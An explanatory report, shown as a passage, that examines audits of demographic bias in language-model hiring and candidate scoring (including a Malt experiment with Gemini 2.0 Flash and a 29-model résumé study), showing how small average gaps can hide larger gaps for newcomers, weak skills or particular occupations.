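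The example of a partial skill match is harder to defend, because the model was slightly more lenient with Arabic-named men who had distant skills. Hoffmann and colleagues do describe stricter treatment of skill mismatches, but for bachelor's-level candidates, who are not a demographic minority. The conclusion also appears under a heading about gender disparities, although its clearest support comes from a comparison between men.

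When a man's name was Arabic, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave slightly more weight to platform reputation and slightly less to experience, a shift of about 0.07 points in each case. Whether Arabic-named newcomers lose out overall depends on which weak signals they have. Those with years of experience elsewhere who have just joined Malt are at a disadvantage, but for those new to both the profession and the platform, the gap is only −0.023, close to the gap at the reference profile.

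Hoffmann and colleagues also write that the model applies "fundamentally different evaluation criteria" to different groups, which seems too strong. The penalties fall in the same order for men with European names and men with Arabic names, with missing experience penalized most, then no reputation, then distant skills. The reported interactions for Arabic names change these professional penalties by roughly 3% to 13%.

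### Remote jobs, rankings and content writing

The researchers also tested whether the job changed the weights. Briefs from large companies produced larger penalties for missing experience and for off-target rates. Full-time briefs also raised the penalty for missing experience. The recruiter's gender had no significant effect.

Remote briefs increased the weight on skills, experience and reputation, and women and Arabic-named men scored slightly lower on them than on other briefs. An Arabic-named newcomer applying for a remote job might therefore face a larger gap than the 0.094 points above, since both his lack of reputation and the remote setting count against him. Testing this would require an interaction term for name, reputation and job type.

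In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Gemini to rank random groups of three profiles for the same brief. Skills became by far the most influential attribute, and the shares of experience and reputation fell sharply. Names, degrees and past employers gained influence. This result led Hoffmann and colleagues to warn that biases too small to notice in individual scores could grow when a model compares candidates directly.

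The evidence for this warning is preliminary, though the warning is plausible because a small preference can decide the order of two similar candidates. The comparison uses each attribute's share of the total weight, so when the shares of experience and reputation fall, the combined share of the other attributes must rise even if their effects have not grown. The ranking prompt in the appendix is also a copy of the scoring prompt, an instruction to score a single profile out of 10, so it is unclear what instruction the model received for ranking. The reported results are main effects, so they do not show whether names interact more strongly with weak signals in a ranking.

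The order of the profiles could also have affected the rankings. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) examined this problem in comparisons of CVs. In results published on Rozado's blog, 22 models picked the first of two candidates 63.5% of the time. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a close relative of the model in the Malt experiment, picked the second more often. Drawing the groups of three at random should spread such an effect fairly evenly across names, but the effect would still add noise to the small coefficients.

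The last variant replaced the developers with writers of web content designed to rank well in search engines. The required skill was writing such content, the close substitute was editorial writing, and the distant one was proofreading. Skills mattered much more than they had for developers, and a simple sum of attributes again explained most of the variation (86.5%). The average gaps were no longer close to zero. Women scored significantly lower on average than European men, though Hoffmann and colleagues call the bias slight, and Arabic-named men scored slightly higher.

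Most freelancers in this field have female first names, so the model was not simply marking down the less common gender. The near-zero averages for developers also do not generalize to every occupation, since the same model, tested with a similar design, penalized women on average in this one. An ordinary comparison of averages would detect this penalty.

### How much rests on sixteen briefs

The 172,800 pairs are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they all describe one job in sixteen lightly edited versions. Scores for the same brief are likely to share its quirks. The researchers allowed for this by clustering their standard errors, which treats each brief, rather than each pair, as an independent piece of evidence. With only sixteen clusters, however, this method can make estimates look more precise than they are.

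Going by the levels in the design, the second regression estimates about 17 interactions for each of the three comparisons, or about 50 in total. If none of them were real, two or three would still pass a 95% significance test by chance, on average. An isolated result such as the +0.019 for distant skills therefore deserves less confidence than the penalties for weak reputation, which appeared at more than one reputation level.

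A larger uncertainty is which names the experiment used. The published design lists three categories of name but not which names, or how many, each contained. If only one or two names represented Arabic men, the −0.068 for missing reputation could be a response to those names and not to Arabic names in general. This is a serious possibility, since the scores Roy and colleagues collected show how differently a model can treat individual names on the same résumé. Running each prompt three times doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because the repetitions use the same names and wording.

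Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. They tested only one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, with one main prompt in one language. The profiles were tidier than real CVs, and the design made unusual combinations of attributes as common as typical ones. That is the right choice for isolating the effect of each attribute, but it means the experiment can't show how often real freelancers on Malt would encounter any of these gaps. The experiment also included no Arabic-named women, so it can't show whether the pattern for Arabic-named men extends to them.

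The researchers' employer, Malt, also had a stake in the result. Its research page, *Research That Powers the Future of Freelancing*, lists Hoffmann as a data scientist and Marc Palyart, another member of the team, as director of machine learning. The page also lists a January 2026 paper in which three of the five researchers trained a smaller model to reproduce a large language model's judgements of how well candidates fit a project. If the large model's judgements depend on names, the smaller model's could too. Malt would presumably prefer reassuring results, but there is little sign that its interests softened the team's conclusion, which is harsher than the team's own estimates.

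### The same question for human recruiters

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed showing the same kind of profiles to people. Deschamps, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Perceptions of the Labor Market*, ran a similar experiment on a large, unnamed European freelance platform. They asked 348 recruiters to read 25 invented profiles each and rate their interest in hiring each person from 1 to 10. The recruiters knew the profiles were invented but had a reason to answer honestly, because the researchers used their ratings to recommend five real freelancers to each of them. The experiment used 20 first names for each combination of gender and origin and included women with Middle Eastern or North African names.

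The recruiters' average gap was close to zero, as Gemini's had been. Middle Eastern and North African names lowered interest in hiring by 0.015 points, with a standard error of 0.053. The gap was −0.062 among profiles with no completed jobs and +0.011 among those with at least one. The difference, −0.073, is close to Gemini's interaction of −0.068 for missing reputation.

The similarity may well be a coincidence. The two human estimates have standard errors of 0.093 and 0.062, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.29 to +0.15. The true interaction could be several times larger than Gemini's, zero, or in the opposite direction. Deschamps and colleagues find little evidence that recruiters weigh professional signals differently by gender or origin. With 8,692 ratings, their experiment is large for a study of human recruiters but far too small to detect an effect of 0.07 points.

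Recruiters did clearly give less weight to a first completed job than Gemini did. It raised their interest by about 0.23 points, while a first project raised Gemini's score by about 0.63, even though the model's scores were less spread out overall. The two experiments covered different mixes of jobs, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that Gemini may put newcomers of every background at a greater disadvantage than human recruiters do.

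Deschamps and colleagues also asked recruiters how likely each freelancer would be to accept an offer. Recruiters rated freelancers with Middle Eastern or North African names 0.075 points lower on this question, a difference significant only at the 10% level. Gemini's "probability of hiring" may combine the recruiter's interest with the freelancer's willingness to accept, so its gap of 0.094 points for Arabic-named newcomers could come from either.

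## How an average gap can hide a conditional one

In the Malt experiment, an Arabic name raised developers' scores by an average of 0.001 points, but it lowered the score by 0.094 points for a newcomer with no completed projects and an otherwise ideal profile. Both figures can be true because the average gap depends on how much the name changes the score for each type of candidate and on how many candidates of each type are in the pool.

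### What goes into an average

Let a type be any combination of professional signals, such as five years of experience, the exact skills and no completed projects. If each type is equally common in both groups, then

average gap = Σ p(t) · d(t)

where p(t) is the share of the pool that belongs to type t, and d(t) is the conditional gap for that type. With only strong and weak candidates, this simplifies to θ + λp, where p is the share of weak candidates.

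In the earlier invented example, group B scored 1 point lower than group A among strong candidates and 5 points lower among weak ones, so θ = −1 and λ = −4. The average gap is −3 if half of the pool is weak and −1.4 if a tenth is, even though the model scores candidates the same way in both cases.

Correspondence experiments keep the types balanced by giving each profile to both groups. Real applicants are rarely so balanced, and any difference in their qualifications adds another term:

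mean of B − mean of A = Σ pB(t) · d(t) + Σ [pB(t) − pA(t)] · scoreA(t)

The left-hand sum is the part of the gap that comes from scoring similar candidates differently. The right-hand sum is the part that comes from differences in the groups' qualifications, weighted by the scores the model gives group A. Economists use this split, called the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, to study wage gaps.

Differences in scoring and qualifications can reinforce each other. If 20% of group A and 40% of group B have weak professional signals, the mean scores are 76 for group A and 69.4 for group B. Of the 6.6-point gap, 2.6 points come from scoring and 4 from qualifications.

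Differences in qualifications and in scoring can also offset each other. Suppose that a quarter of group A's candidates but only a sixth of group B's are weak. Both groups then average exactly 75, because group B's better qualifications raise its average by 1.67 points and the model's scoring lowers it by the same amount. An auditor who saw only the averages would find no gap, even though the model scores group B lower at both levels.

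### Dilution and cancellation

Even in a balanced pool, conditional gaps can disappear from an average in two ways.

An average dilutes a gap that affects few candidates. If the model takes 4 points from group B's weak candidates and nothing from its strong ones, and 5% of the pool is weak, the average gap is −0.2. The average still has the right sign, so a large enough sample would reveal it. But if scores vary equally among weak and strong candidates, getting equally clear evidence from the overall average takes a pool 20 times as large as the one needed when comparing only the weak candidates in it.

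Cancellation occurs when the model favours a group among some candidates and penalises it among others. In the earlier reversal example, group B leads by 2 points among strong candidates and trails by 2 among weak ones. If half of the pool is weak, the average gap is exactly zero, and more data will not change that. With 20% weak candidates the average is +1.2, and with 80% it is −1.2. Auditors using these three pools could therefore conclude that the same model favours group B, treats both groups equally or penalises group B.

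In a balanced pool, the score gaps at strong and weak signals can cancel completely only if they favor different groups. If group B's advantage shrinks from 6 points to 2 when the signal is weak, group B still has an average advantage in every mix of strong-signal and weak-signal candidates.

### Rebuilding the Malt average

Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates for Arabic-named men show both processes. Each interaction contributes to the average gap in proportion to its share of the scored pairs. One year of experience, for example, was one of three experience levels, so its interaction applies to a third of the pairs. A preference for remote work was a mismatch only when the brief required on-site work, so that interaction applies to half of a half, or a quarter, of the pairs.

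| Term | Coefficient | Share of pairs | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic name at the reference profile (θ) | −0.026 | All | −0.0260 |
| No projects, no badge | −0.068 | 1/5 | −0.0136 |
| Five projects, no badge | −0.039 | 1/5 | −0.0078 |
| One year of experience | +0.071 | 1/3 | +0.0237 |
| Prefers remote work, job is on site | +0.029 | 1/4 | +0.0073 |
| Rate €100 below target | +0.033 | 1/5 | +0.0066 |
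| Distant skills | +0.019 | 1/3 | +0.0063 |

The negative terms add up to −0.047 and the positive ones to +0.044, which leaves about −0.004. The penalty for having no projects is 0.068 points, but it applies to only a fifth of the pairs, so it lowers the average by 0.014. The milder treatment of inexperienced candidates more than offsets that reduction.

This is close but not equal to the reported average of +0.001. The table also omits the interaction between an Arabic name and a bachelor's degree, which Hoffmann and colleagues report from their separate comparison of degrees. Including it (−0.011 for half of the pairs) changes the total to −0.009.

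This kind of regression matches each group's mean score exactly, so a complete list of interactions would reproduce the reported average, apart from rounding. The missing 0.005 to 0.010 points must therefore come mostly from interactions without published figures, such as those for nine years of experience or a close substitute for the required skills. These interactions wouldn't have to be large, since one of +0.015 that applied to a third of the pairs would add 0.005.

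The same coefficients give quite different averages for other pools. The estimates below treat the unpublished interactions as zero and leave out the degree term. Including it would lower each figure by about 0.006.

| Pool | Average gap, Arabic minus European |
|---|---|
| The whole design | −0.004 |
| Everyone has at least five years of experience | −0.027 |
| Newcomers with no projects | −0.050 |
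| Newcomers with no projects and at least five years of experience | −0.074 |
| One year of experience, strong reputation | +0.065 |

When the pool includes only newcomers, the gap reappears at about 0.05 points. It is smaller than the 0.094-point gap for the otherwise ideal newcomer because many newcomers in the design also have one year of experience, distant skills or a low rate, and the model penalises these traits slightly less when the name is Arabic.

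The second row of the table is probably the most relevant to an employer. Every brief in the experiment asked for at least five years of experience, yet a third of the profiles had only one. A real job with that requirement would presumably attract fewer juniors, and without them the average gap would be −0.027, about the same as at the reference profile. The average is therefore near zero largely because the experiment made all three levels of experience equally common. That works for studying how the model weighs each attribute, but it makes the average a poor guide to any particular pool of applicants.

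All of these gaps are still small, and several of the coefficients behind them are uncertain.

### What 0.09 points can do near a cutoff

A gap of 0.09 points changes the outcome only for candidates who score close to the cutoff, so its effect depends on how many scores fall there. Suppose that scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.3, the figure for the whole Malt design, and that Arabic-named candidates score 0.09 points lower throughout. If 50% of European-named candidates pass, 47.2% of Arabic-named candidates do. If only 10% of European-named candidates pass, 8.8% of Arabic-named candidates do. The difference in percentage points is smaller at the stricter cutoff, but the impact ratio falls from 0.94 to 0.88.

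A standard deviation of 1.3 is too wide for many real shortlists, however, because most of the spread came from the large penalty for having one year of experience. The total variance was about 1.69. The published penalties imply that experience accounts for 1.16 of this and reputation for roughly 0.18. Experienced newcomers all share the same reputation and have no large experience penalty, so the variance among them is about 0.35, or a standard deviation of 0.6.

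| Pool | Standard deviation | Arabic-named pass rate when 50% of European-named candidates pass | Arabic-named pass rate when 10% of European-named candidates pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All profiles | 1.3 | 47.2% | 8.8% |
| Experienced newcomers | 0.6 | 44.0% | 7.6% |

The impact ratio in the bottom right-hand cell is 0.76, below the four-fifths threshold. The same tiny gap can therefore look harmless in a mixed pool but fail a standard test among similar candidates at a strict cutoff. The ratio is calculated from an assumed distribution, however, and the average gap among experienced newcomers may be closer to 0.07 than 0.09. At 0.07, the ratio would be just above the threshold.

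Language models also tend to give round scores, which makes a smooth curve unrealistic. If a model gives only whole numbers, the gap in mean scores equals the sum of the gaps in pass rates at every cutoff. A gap of 0.09 could mean that 9% of Arabic-named candidates drop from 7 to 6 because of their names while everyone else's score stays the same. The pass rate for Arabic-named candidates would then be 9 percentage points lower at an employer with a cutoff of 7, but unchanged at one with a cutoff of 6 or 8.

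Gaps can also cancel when the cutoffs are added up. In the Texas teaching applications, the differences GPT-3.5 showed at cutoffs of 4 and 5 ran in opposite directions, so they partly offset each other in the average rating.

### Pooled results from four million applications

Evidence for masking also comes from real applicants. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The hiring company pymetrics had screened all of them using online games, rather than a language model that scored résumés. Applicants played 12 or 16 games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, planning ability and trust. For each client, pymetrics trained an algorithm to distinguish the play of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people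 in its database. The algorithm then recommended or rejected each applicant.

With all positions pooled, the algorithms recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, well above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, and the other ratios were higher. Researchers at pymetrics had also pooled the positions in an earlier analysis and found nothing that would prompt scrutiny under the rule.

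Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant, and they excluded positions with too few applicants of known race. After a correction for testing many positions, 10.62% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.32% against Asian applicants. Those positions received 25.87% of all applications from Black applicants and 14.74% of those from Asian applicants.

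Grouping similar jobs hid the problem almost as much as pooling all jobs. In computing and mathematical occupations, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.809, just above the 0.8 threshold, although about one in six positions showed adverse impact. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group where a ratio fell below the threshold.

Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger with an algorithm that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, so the opposite gaps cancel and the overall rates match. Their data look more like dilution than cancellation, because only 0.5% of positions showed adverse impact against White applicants, leaving few large disadvantages to balance those against Black applicants. Smaller differences may still have offset each other, and the pooled rates also depend on which positions each group applied for.

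A gap of 5.8 percentage points between White and Black applicants remained in the pooled data. An auditor who looked at the rates, and not just at whether their ratio passed 0.8, would have noticed it.

These results are also not conditional gaps in the sense of the Malt estimates, because real applicants for a position may have played the games differently. The researchers had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. Their data show that pooling can hide large differences in outcomes between jobs, but they don't show how much of each difference comes from unequal treatment of similar people.

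### Opposite gaps in different occupations

*Automating inequality?*, a study of language models published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in November 2026, provides a clearer example of cancellation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), which draws on the paper and a Bocconi University summary, the researchers had six models generate 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, which works out to 60 for each combination of model and occupation. They randomly assigned gender in the prompts, then measured differences in the writing separately from differences in the later screening.

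The average gender gap in screening scores was close to zero, but women were at a disadvantage in some male-dominated occupations and at an advantage in some female-dominated ones. In SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), Carlos Carrasco Farré, a professor of AI at Toulouse Business School, says the score gap was about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations. He adds that in occupations where fewer than 10% of workers are women, a woman's chance of passing the initial screen was 4.8 percentage points lower than a man's.

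Carrasco Farré concludes that an AI system can seem fair on average without being fair in any particular occupation. This is possible, but the figures he cites describe the most segregated occupations. If the gap changes gradually from a penalty to an advantage as the share of women rises, it should be small in some occupations between those extremes. The near-zero average also depends on the mix of 98 occupations. A construction firm that recruits only for male-dominated trades would see the penalty without the offsetting advantage.

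He also suggests that this cancellation explains why earlier studies of gender bias contradicted each other. It could explain some of the disagreement, since researchers have tested different jobs. But their models, prompts and outcomes also differed, and results in the new study varied by model and by whether a name or an explicit statement conveyed gender.

The Malt results do not fit the occupational pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash penalised women on average in content writing, a mostly female field, but not in software development, a mostly male one. Results from two occupations and one model can't overturn a pattern found across 98 occupations and six models, but they suggest that an auditor should not infer the direction of a gap from a job's gender balance.

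*Gender Bias in Automated CV Evaluation* (Cruz, Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa, 2026), a smaller experiment, also found gender gaps that differed systematically by occupation. It used more than 14,000 synthetic CVs based on the Mexican labour market and changed only the name and stated gender.

Gaps that cancel out across occupations are also harder to correct. Adding points to every woman's score would reduce the penalty in male-dominated occupations but enlarge the advantage in female-dominated ones. According to Carrasco Farré, telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women overcorrected, raising women's scores by more than 20%. Neither instruction targets the occupations where women are at a disadvantage.

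In this study the gap depends on the job, not on a weak signal in the application. Averaging over occupations works the same way as averaging over types of candidate, but the result does not show that models penalise women more when their applications show little experience or a partial skill match.

### Offsetting routes to the same score

Effects can also cancel within a single occupation if gender affects a score in more than one way. For *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built 60,884 synthetic résumés for five occupations. They used US population data so that education, experience, names and places of residence varied with gender and race much as they do among real workers. Language models scored each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100.

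A correspondence experiment deliberately removes differences in qualifications between groups. Yu and colleagues kept them and tried to separate their influence from that of other information:

total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

The total effect is the change in the average score if all applicants were men instead of women, with their qualifications and proxies changing accordingly. Qualifications here are education and years of experience. Proxies are the name and address, which can suggest a person's gender or race. The direct effect is the change in the average score if gender changed but qualifications and proxies stayed the same.

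Suppose a model favours women by 2 points when everything else is equal, but men in the pool have more experience, which earns them 2 points. The total effect is zero, and comparing average scores would reveal neither influence. The effects offset each other in the same way in the example where both groups averaged 75.

Yu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and demographic attribute, covering both race and gender. In six of them, the direct effect and the combined effect through qualifications and proxies were both significant but had opposite signs, and the total effect was indistinguishable from zero. In 53 combinations, the effects through qualifications and through proxies were both significant, and these could also reinforce or offset each other.

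Six in 120 is 5%, so near-complete cancellation was uncommon. A total effect counted as negligible whenever its 95% confidence interval included zero, so some of the six may have had a small total effect that the test was too imprecise to detect.

The direct effect is the hardest to interpret. It was significant in 49 of the 80 combinations where the résumé did not state the applicant's gender or race. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the models infer gender or race from other details and use it in scoring. But a model that sees only a résumé has to infer gender from details on the page, such as the name, and the analysis is supposed to hold those details constant. One possible explanation is that the researchers grouped detailed categories to make the estimates more stable. If names within a group still differ in how male or female they seem, part of a name's effect could be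 counted in the direct effect.

A photograph conveys gender but is not one of the proxies in the calculation. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

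## Do other experiments find larger penalties for weak candidates?

The Malt estimates come from one old model and mostly from one kind of job. Wang and colleagues tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment, and their figures for candidates with no work experience come closest to a second test. The penalty was clearly larger for those candidates in only one of three groups. Other researchers have weakened candidates in different ways, and in one experiment the penalty was larger for candidates with strong signals.

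### A choice between two résumés

Wang and colleagues built their résumés from US government data on what each occupation requires. For each occupation, they generated 100 candidates with randomly drawn education, grades, work experience, technology skills and levels of five general skills. They then made eight versions of each candidate, one for every combination of gender (man or woman), race (White or Black) and disability status. A short block near the top of the résumé stated all three, so the models did not have to infer them from a name. Each model compared 400 pairs of candidates per occupation and answered "1" or "2", for a total of 70,800 choices.

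The two candidates in a pair always came from different profiles, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effect of group membership from the effect of qualifications:

log(chance of picking i / chance of picking j) = Σ β·(difference in group) + Σ δ·(difference in qualifications) + γ·(difference in position)

Each β is a log discrimination ratio. Suppose a man and a woman have identical qualifications and a model picks the woman 53 times out of 100. The ratio is 53/47, or about 1.13, and its natural logarithm is 0.12. Zero would mean no preference, and a negative value would mean the model favored the man.

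Across the 20 post-trained models, the log discrimination ratio was +0.119 for women, +0.079 for Black candidates and −0.066 for disabled candidates. In an otherwise even contest, a woman would beat a man about 53.0% of the time, a Black candidate would beat a White one 52.0%, and a disabled candidate would beat a nondisabled one 48.3%. All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates. The direction of the disability effect varied between models, so −0.066 averages penalties and some advantages.

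Wang and colleagues describe the advantage for women as comparable to roughly one more year of education. A year of education added 0.122 to the log odds and a year of work experience added 0.522, so the advantage is also worth less than three months of experience. Both comparisons are correct, but the one with education makes the effect sound much bigger.

### When the work experience section is missing

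A missing work experience section greatly hurt every candidate. It reduced the odds for a nondisabled White man with 14 years of education by about 90% (a drop of about 2.3 in log odds), before counting the effect of the lost years of experience.

The differences between groups are tiny by comparison. In the earlier estimates, only disabled candidates faced a larger penalty, while women kept a smaller advantage and Black candidates saw no clear change. The extra loss for disabled candidates was 0.050, about 2% of the main penalty. Its 95% interval runs from 0.018 to 0.081, so the effect is probably real but could be much smaller than estimated.

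A woman's chance of beating an otherwise identical man is 53.4% when both have experience and 52.4% when both lack it. A disabled candidate's chance of beating an otherwise identical nondisabled one falls from 48.2% to 47.0% when both lack experience.

These gaps matter mostly when both candidates lack experience, because a newcomer competing with an experienced candidate will usually lose regardless of what the résumé states about gender or disability.

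The résumés also make it hard to tell whether the missing jobs or the missing skills are responsible. Evidence of the five general skills appeared only in the bullet points under each job, so a candidate with no jobs also had no visible skills. The experiment did not test whether models would treat disabled applicants better if they listed their skills somewhere else.

### Low skills

Wang and colleagues' second conditional finding, which seems to favour the three groups, is that models "reward the same qualifications more generously for marginalised-group candidates". A one-standard-deviation increase in general skills raised a nondisabled White man's log odds by 0.192. This gain was larger by 0.129 for women, 0.118 for Black candidates and 0.138 for disabled candidates.

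But a steeper reward for strong skills is also a steeper penalty for weak ones. Adding the interactions to the average gaps gives a rough idea of what happens at each end, with other qualifications held at their averages:

| Log odds, compared with the majority group | Skills one standard deviation below average | Average skills | Skills one standard deviation above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.010 | +0.119 | +0.248 |
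| Black candidates | −0.039 | +0.079 | +0.197 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.204 | −0.066 | +0.071 |

On these figures, low skills eliminate women's advantage, put Black candidates slightly behind, and triple the disability penalty. These changes are about three to six times as large as those for missing experience. This is the best evidence from these experiments that models score a group less favorably when a signal is weak, although Wang and colleagues present the result as a premium for strong candidates.

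The calculation should be treated with caution because it assumes that the effect of skills is linear, and the regression includes candidates whose skills were not shown to the models. Skill levels also vary between occupations as well as between candidates, so part of the interaction may reflect the kind of job. The three interactions are oddly similar, given that the same models favour women and Black candidates on average and penalise disabled candidates. Taken literally, they imply that a disabled Black woman's skills would count three times as much as a nondisabled White man's. The cause may have little to do with any particular group, as seemed likely for missing experience in the Malt results.

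The pattern was different for other qualifications. Each year of work experience was worth slightly more to women (by 0.021) and Black candidates (by 0.009) but slightly less to disabled candidates (by 0.008). Grades were worth about the same to everyone. So even within a single experiment, whether a weak record hurts a group more depends on which part of the record is weak.

### Before and after post-training

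Wang and colleagues could also test a version of ten of the 20 models from before post-training. All ten are open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. Both versions of a model have the same architecture, so comparing them gives good evidence about what post-training does.

Before post-training, the models barely responded to anything on the résumé. Afterwards, the average advantage had grown by 396% for women and 413% for Black candidates, and the disability penalty had grown by 152%. The extra loss from missing experience also appeared at this stage. Post-training changed that interaction by −0.067 for women, −0.054 for Black candidates and −0.072 for disabled candidates. Adding up the coefficients gives the gaps for candidates with and without experience:

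| Log odds, ten matched pairs of models | Before, with experience | Before, without experience | After, with experience | After, without experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | +0.025 | +0.022 | +0.149 | +0.080 |
| Black candidates | +0.019 | +0.020 | +0.116 | +0.063 |
| Disabled candidates | −0.034 | −0.047 | −0.089 | −0.173 |

After post-training, women and Black candidates without experience had a larger advantage than before, though a smaller one than those with experience had. Wang and colleagues' statement that post-training "introduces these penalties" is therefore misleading for these groups. It fits disabled candidates, because post-training made things worse for all of them and worst for those who had never worked.

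The percentages also need careful reading, because a model that answers almost at random will have small coefficients for everything, whatever its preferences. Post-training made the models far more consistent, and the weights on qualifications rose by 235% to 352%, more than the disability penalty did. Measured against work experience, that penalty shrank from the equivalent of 4.4 months to 2.6, and the advantage for women grew only from 3.3 months to 3.8.

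Noise is a less convincing explanation for the interactions with missing experience. The interactions for women and Black candidates were practically zero before post-training, so multiplying them would have left them near zero. But the early estimates are imprecise, so a small interaction might already have been there.

The matched pairs also suggest that the interactions differ a lot between models. After post-training, the interaction for disabled candidates was −0.084 in these ten models but only −0.050 across all 20. If the pooled figure is roughly an average, the other ten models, which include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have had an interaction of about −0.015 for disabled candidates, −0.01 for women and slightly above zero for Black candidates. These estimates are rough because pooled regressions are not simple averages, but the pooled figures may not apply to the large commercial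 model an employer uses.

The standard errors do not reflect this variation. Wang and colleagues clustered them by occupation, which accounts for how results might differ across other jobs but not across other models. They chose this because there were too few models to cluster by model reliably, and they checked that their main results on average gaps held when they clustered by both occupation and model.

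### Training data and internal measurements

Disabled candidates did worst in almost every comparison, and Wang and colleagues looked for the reason in the post-training data. Olmo-3, from the research institute AI2, is the only model family in the experiment with fully open training data. The researchers used language models to sort 110,295 safety-related examples by whether they mentioned gender, race or disability. Human judgements of samples agreed with the models' labels at least 98% of the time overall.

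Gender came up in 5.8% of the examples, race in 5.1% and disability in 4.6%. The gap was wider in examples about how people in the group are or should be treated, where disability came up 22% less often than gender and 33% less often than race. In examples that argued for the group's equal standing, disability came up 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

A model plausibly learns less about treating disabled people fairly if it sees fewer examples about disability, but the researchers did not test this directly by retraining a model with more of them. The counts don't predict the order of the other two groups either. Race had more examples than gender in both of the narrower categories, yet post-training raised the advantage for women more than for Black candidates. The safety examples also make up only about 5% of the dataset.

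The team then gave the larger Olmo-3 model two nondisabled White male candidates, changed one label on the first (to "disabled", for example), and recorded how the model's internal state changed at each layer, or stage of processing. They measured how far that change pushed the model towards answering "1", which would pick the first candidate, and averaged the result over 1,770 pairs. They also compared the versions of the model before and after post-training.

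At the last layer, post-training had shifted this push by +0.440 for race, +0.267 for gender and −0.083 for disability. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was positive (+0.049) but the smallest of the three. Disability also had the least favourable shift in the two other model pairs the team examined.

These measurements add less than they seem to. At the last layer, a push towards answering "1" is almost the same as the answer, so the figures there are largely the model's behaviour in other units. The earlier layers show that the groups diverge gradually as the model processes the text, but they don't show why this happens.

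The researchers did not count examples about people with little experience, and their internal test changed the demographic label but not the candidate's qualifications. The counts and internal measurements therefore offer a possible reason for the average disability penalty, but they don't explain why it grows when experience is missing.

### Weakening candidates on purpose

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), a July preprint, describes an attempt to provoke bias in three current models, one of them open-weight. The audit made the candidates weaker, loosened the prompt's instructions and added the kind of "culture fit" language that real employers use. Racial and gender bias was very small to begin with and stayed very small under all these conditions.

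The audit included a positive control, a test with a known answer, which confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidate quality. This matters because a model that ignores most of a résumé will look fair by accident. *Fairness Is Not Enough* reports an audit of eight AI platforms in which several that seemed relatively unbiased could not distinguish relevant from irrelevant experience.

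However, when a model's scores reflect a large difference in quality, this shows only that the test can detect large effects. The test might still miss a difference of a few hundredths in how the model treats two groups. A better control for small effects would be to add a small interaction to the scores and check whether the analysis finds it.

The result may not conflict with the experiment on 29 models. Missing experience changed a woman's chance in an even contest by about one percentage point, which many researchers would also call very small. The clearest larger penalty in that experiment was for disability, while the reassuring conclusion in *Minimal But Conditional* is about race and gender. Weakening candidates in general could also hide opposing effects, like those for reputation and experience at Malt.

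The models preferred candidates who appeared more experienced, but most of this apparent age bias came from how the résumés were built. The rest was modest and appeared when the prompt was casual. The open-weight model also reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status. Wang and colleagues also stated gender, race and disability explicitly, which may be one reason they found effects where audits that rely on subtler cues do not.

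### High grades and elite degrees in China

The strongest evidence against a general rule comes from *Algorithmic Bias as a Situated Practice*, a study presented at a sociology conference in August 2026. Several language models selected and ranked fictional candidates for each of 385,395 Chinese job advertisements. The candidates' gender, grades and university prestige varied independently.

High grades and a degree from an elite university both helped women less than men, with interactions of −0.113 for grades and −0.066 for the degree. If these coefficients are log odds, as is usual for selection decisions, high grades that doubled a man's odds would multiply a woman's by only about 1.8. When the prompt simulated time pressure, the interaction with high grades became more negative by 0.045, which would lower the woman's multiple to about 1.7.

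The abstract also reports that women had 35% lower odds of selection than men. The wording doesn't make clear whether this figure applies to all women or only to those with high grades. If it applies only to those with high grades and comes from the same regression, women with ordinary grades would have about 27% lower odds. The penalty would then be large at both grade levels, and larger for women with high grades.

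The gender penalty here is smaller for weak candidates. A woman with poor grades and an ordinary degree still does badly overall, because the models prefer good grades and elite universities, but she loses less for being a woman than a top female graduate does. An auditor who tested only weak applications would underestimate the gender penalty.

The contrast with the US experiment is striking because both tested grades. Wang and colleagues found that higher grades were worth about the same to women and men, with an interaction of +0.009 that could easily be zero. The experiments differ in country, job advertisements, prompts and probably models, so we can't tell which difference matters. They also differ in which gender the models favoured on average.

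In both the US and Chinese experiments, though, the gender that the models already favoured gained more from a strong signal. Women were ahead in the US experiment and gained more than men from strong general skills, while men were ahead in the Chinese one and gained more than women from high grades. Disabled candidates do not fit this pattern, since they were behind on average but gained more from strong skills than nondisabled candidates did.

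With several hundred thousand advertisements, even trivial interactions would be statistically significant, so the tiny p-values in the Chinese study are little evidence of importance. But its interaction of −0.113 is nearly three times as large as the one between gender and missing experience in the US study, assuming both are in log odds.

### Equally and unequally qualified pairs

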